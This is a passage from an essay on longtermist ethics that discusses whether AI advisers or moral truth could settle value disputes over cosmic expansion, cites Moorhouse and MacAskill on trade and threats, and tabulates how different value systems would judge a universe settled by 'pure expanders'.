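AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and faulty reasoning, and could run billions of simulated reflections for each person. That would settle some disagreements, but not those between people who have made no mistake and simply start from different values. Past moral progress isn't much of a guarantee of future progress either, because part of it came from mistreated groups that campaigned for themselves. Chickens can't campaign, and developers could design digital minds that never complain.

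Discovering the moral truth wouldn't necessarily change a pure expander. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish people who want to do a particular thing they believe is good from people who want to do whatever is good, and who would therefore change course if they found they were wrong. A pure expander needn't have either motive.

The content of the moral truth also matters. If everyone agreed that each civilisation should put its own people first, they would still fight over the same galaxies. If the truth were that humans should make way for better minds, agreement would end the conflict, but on terms many people would refuse. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in partial agreement combined with trade, and Baum and Owe's division between the Earth and the rest of the cosmos is one such bargain. But Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that threats could wipe out the gains from trade. For instance,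 an agent might threaten to create vast suffering because it knows that others will make concessions to prevent it.

### How each view judges a universe of pure expanders

| What someone values | Their judgement | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The greatest total welfare | Catastrophe | If good civilisations would take little of the space anyway, much less is lost |
| Preventing suffering above all | Nothing lost, or even a gain, if the expanders can't suffer; a catastrophe if they do | How much suffering the alternative would contain |
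| Variety | Loss | One design everywhere would be a catastrophe; a rich ecosystem might be a small loss |
| Untouched nature | Catastrophe | Little, since almost any large-scale settlement would also be one |
| Spreading life and ecosystems | Catastrophe | Large preserves that the expanders left alone |
| One's own people only | Catastrophe if the expanders reach them, otherwise nothing | Distance, or an agent that spares the Earth |
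| Growth or intelligence for its own sake | Nothing lost, and perhaps a triumph | Waste that reduces total growth or thought |
| As many paperclips as possible | Catastrophe | Nothing, unless the expanders make paperclips |
| Whatever the cosmic host prefers | Unknown | Who belongs to the host and what they want |
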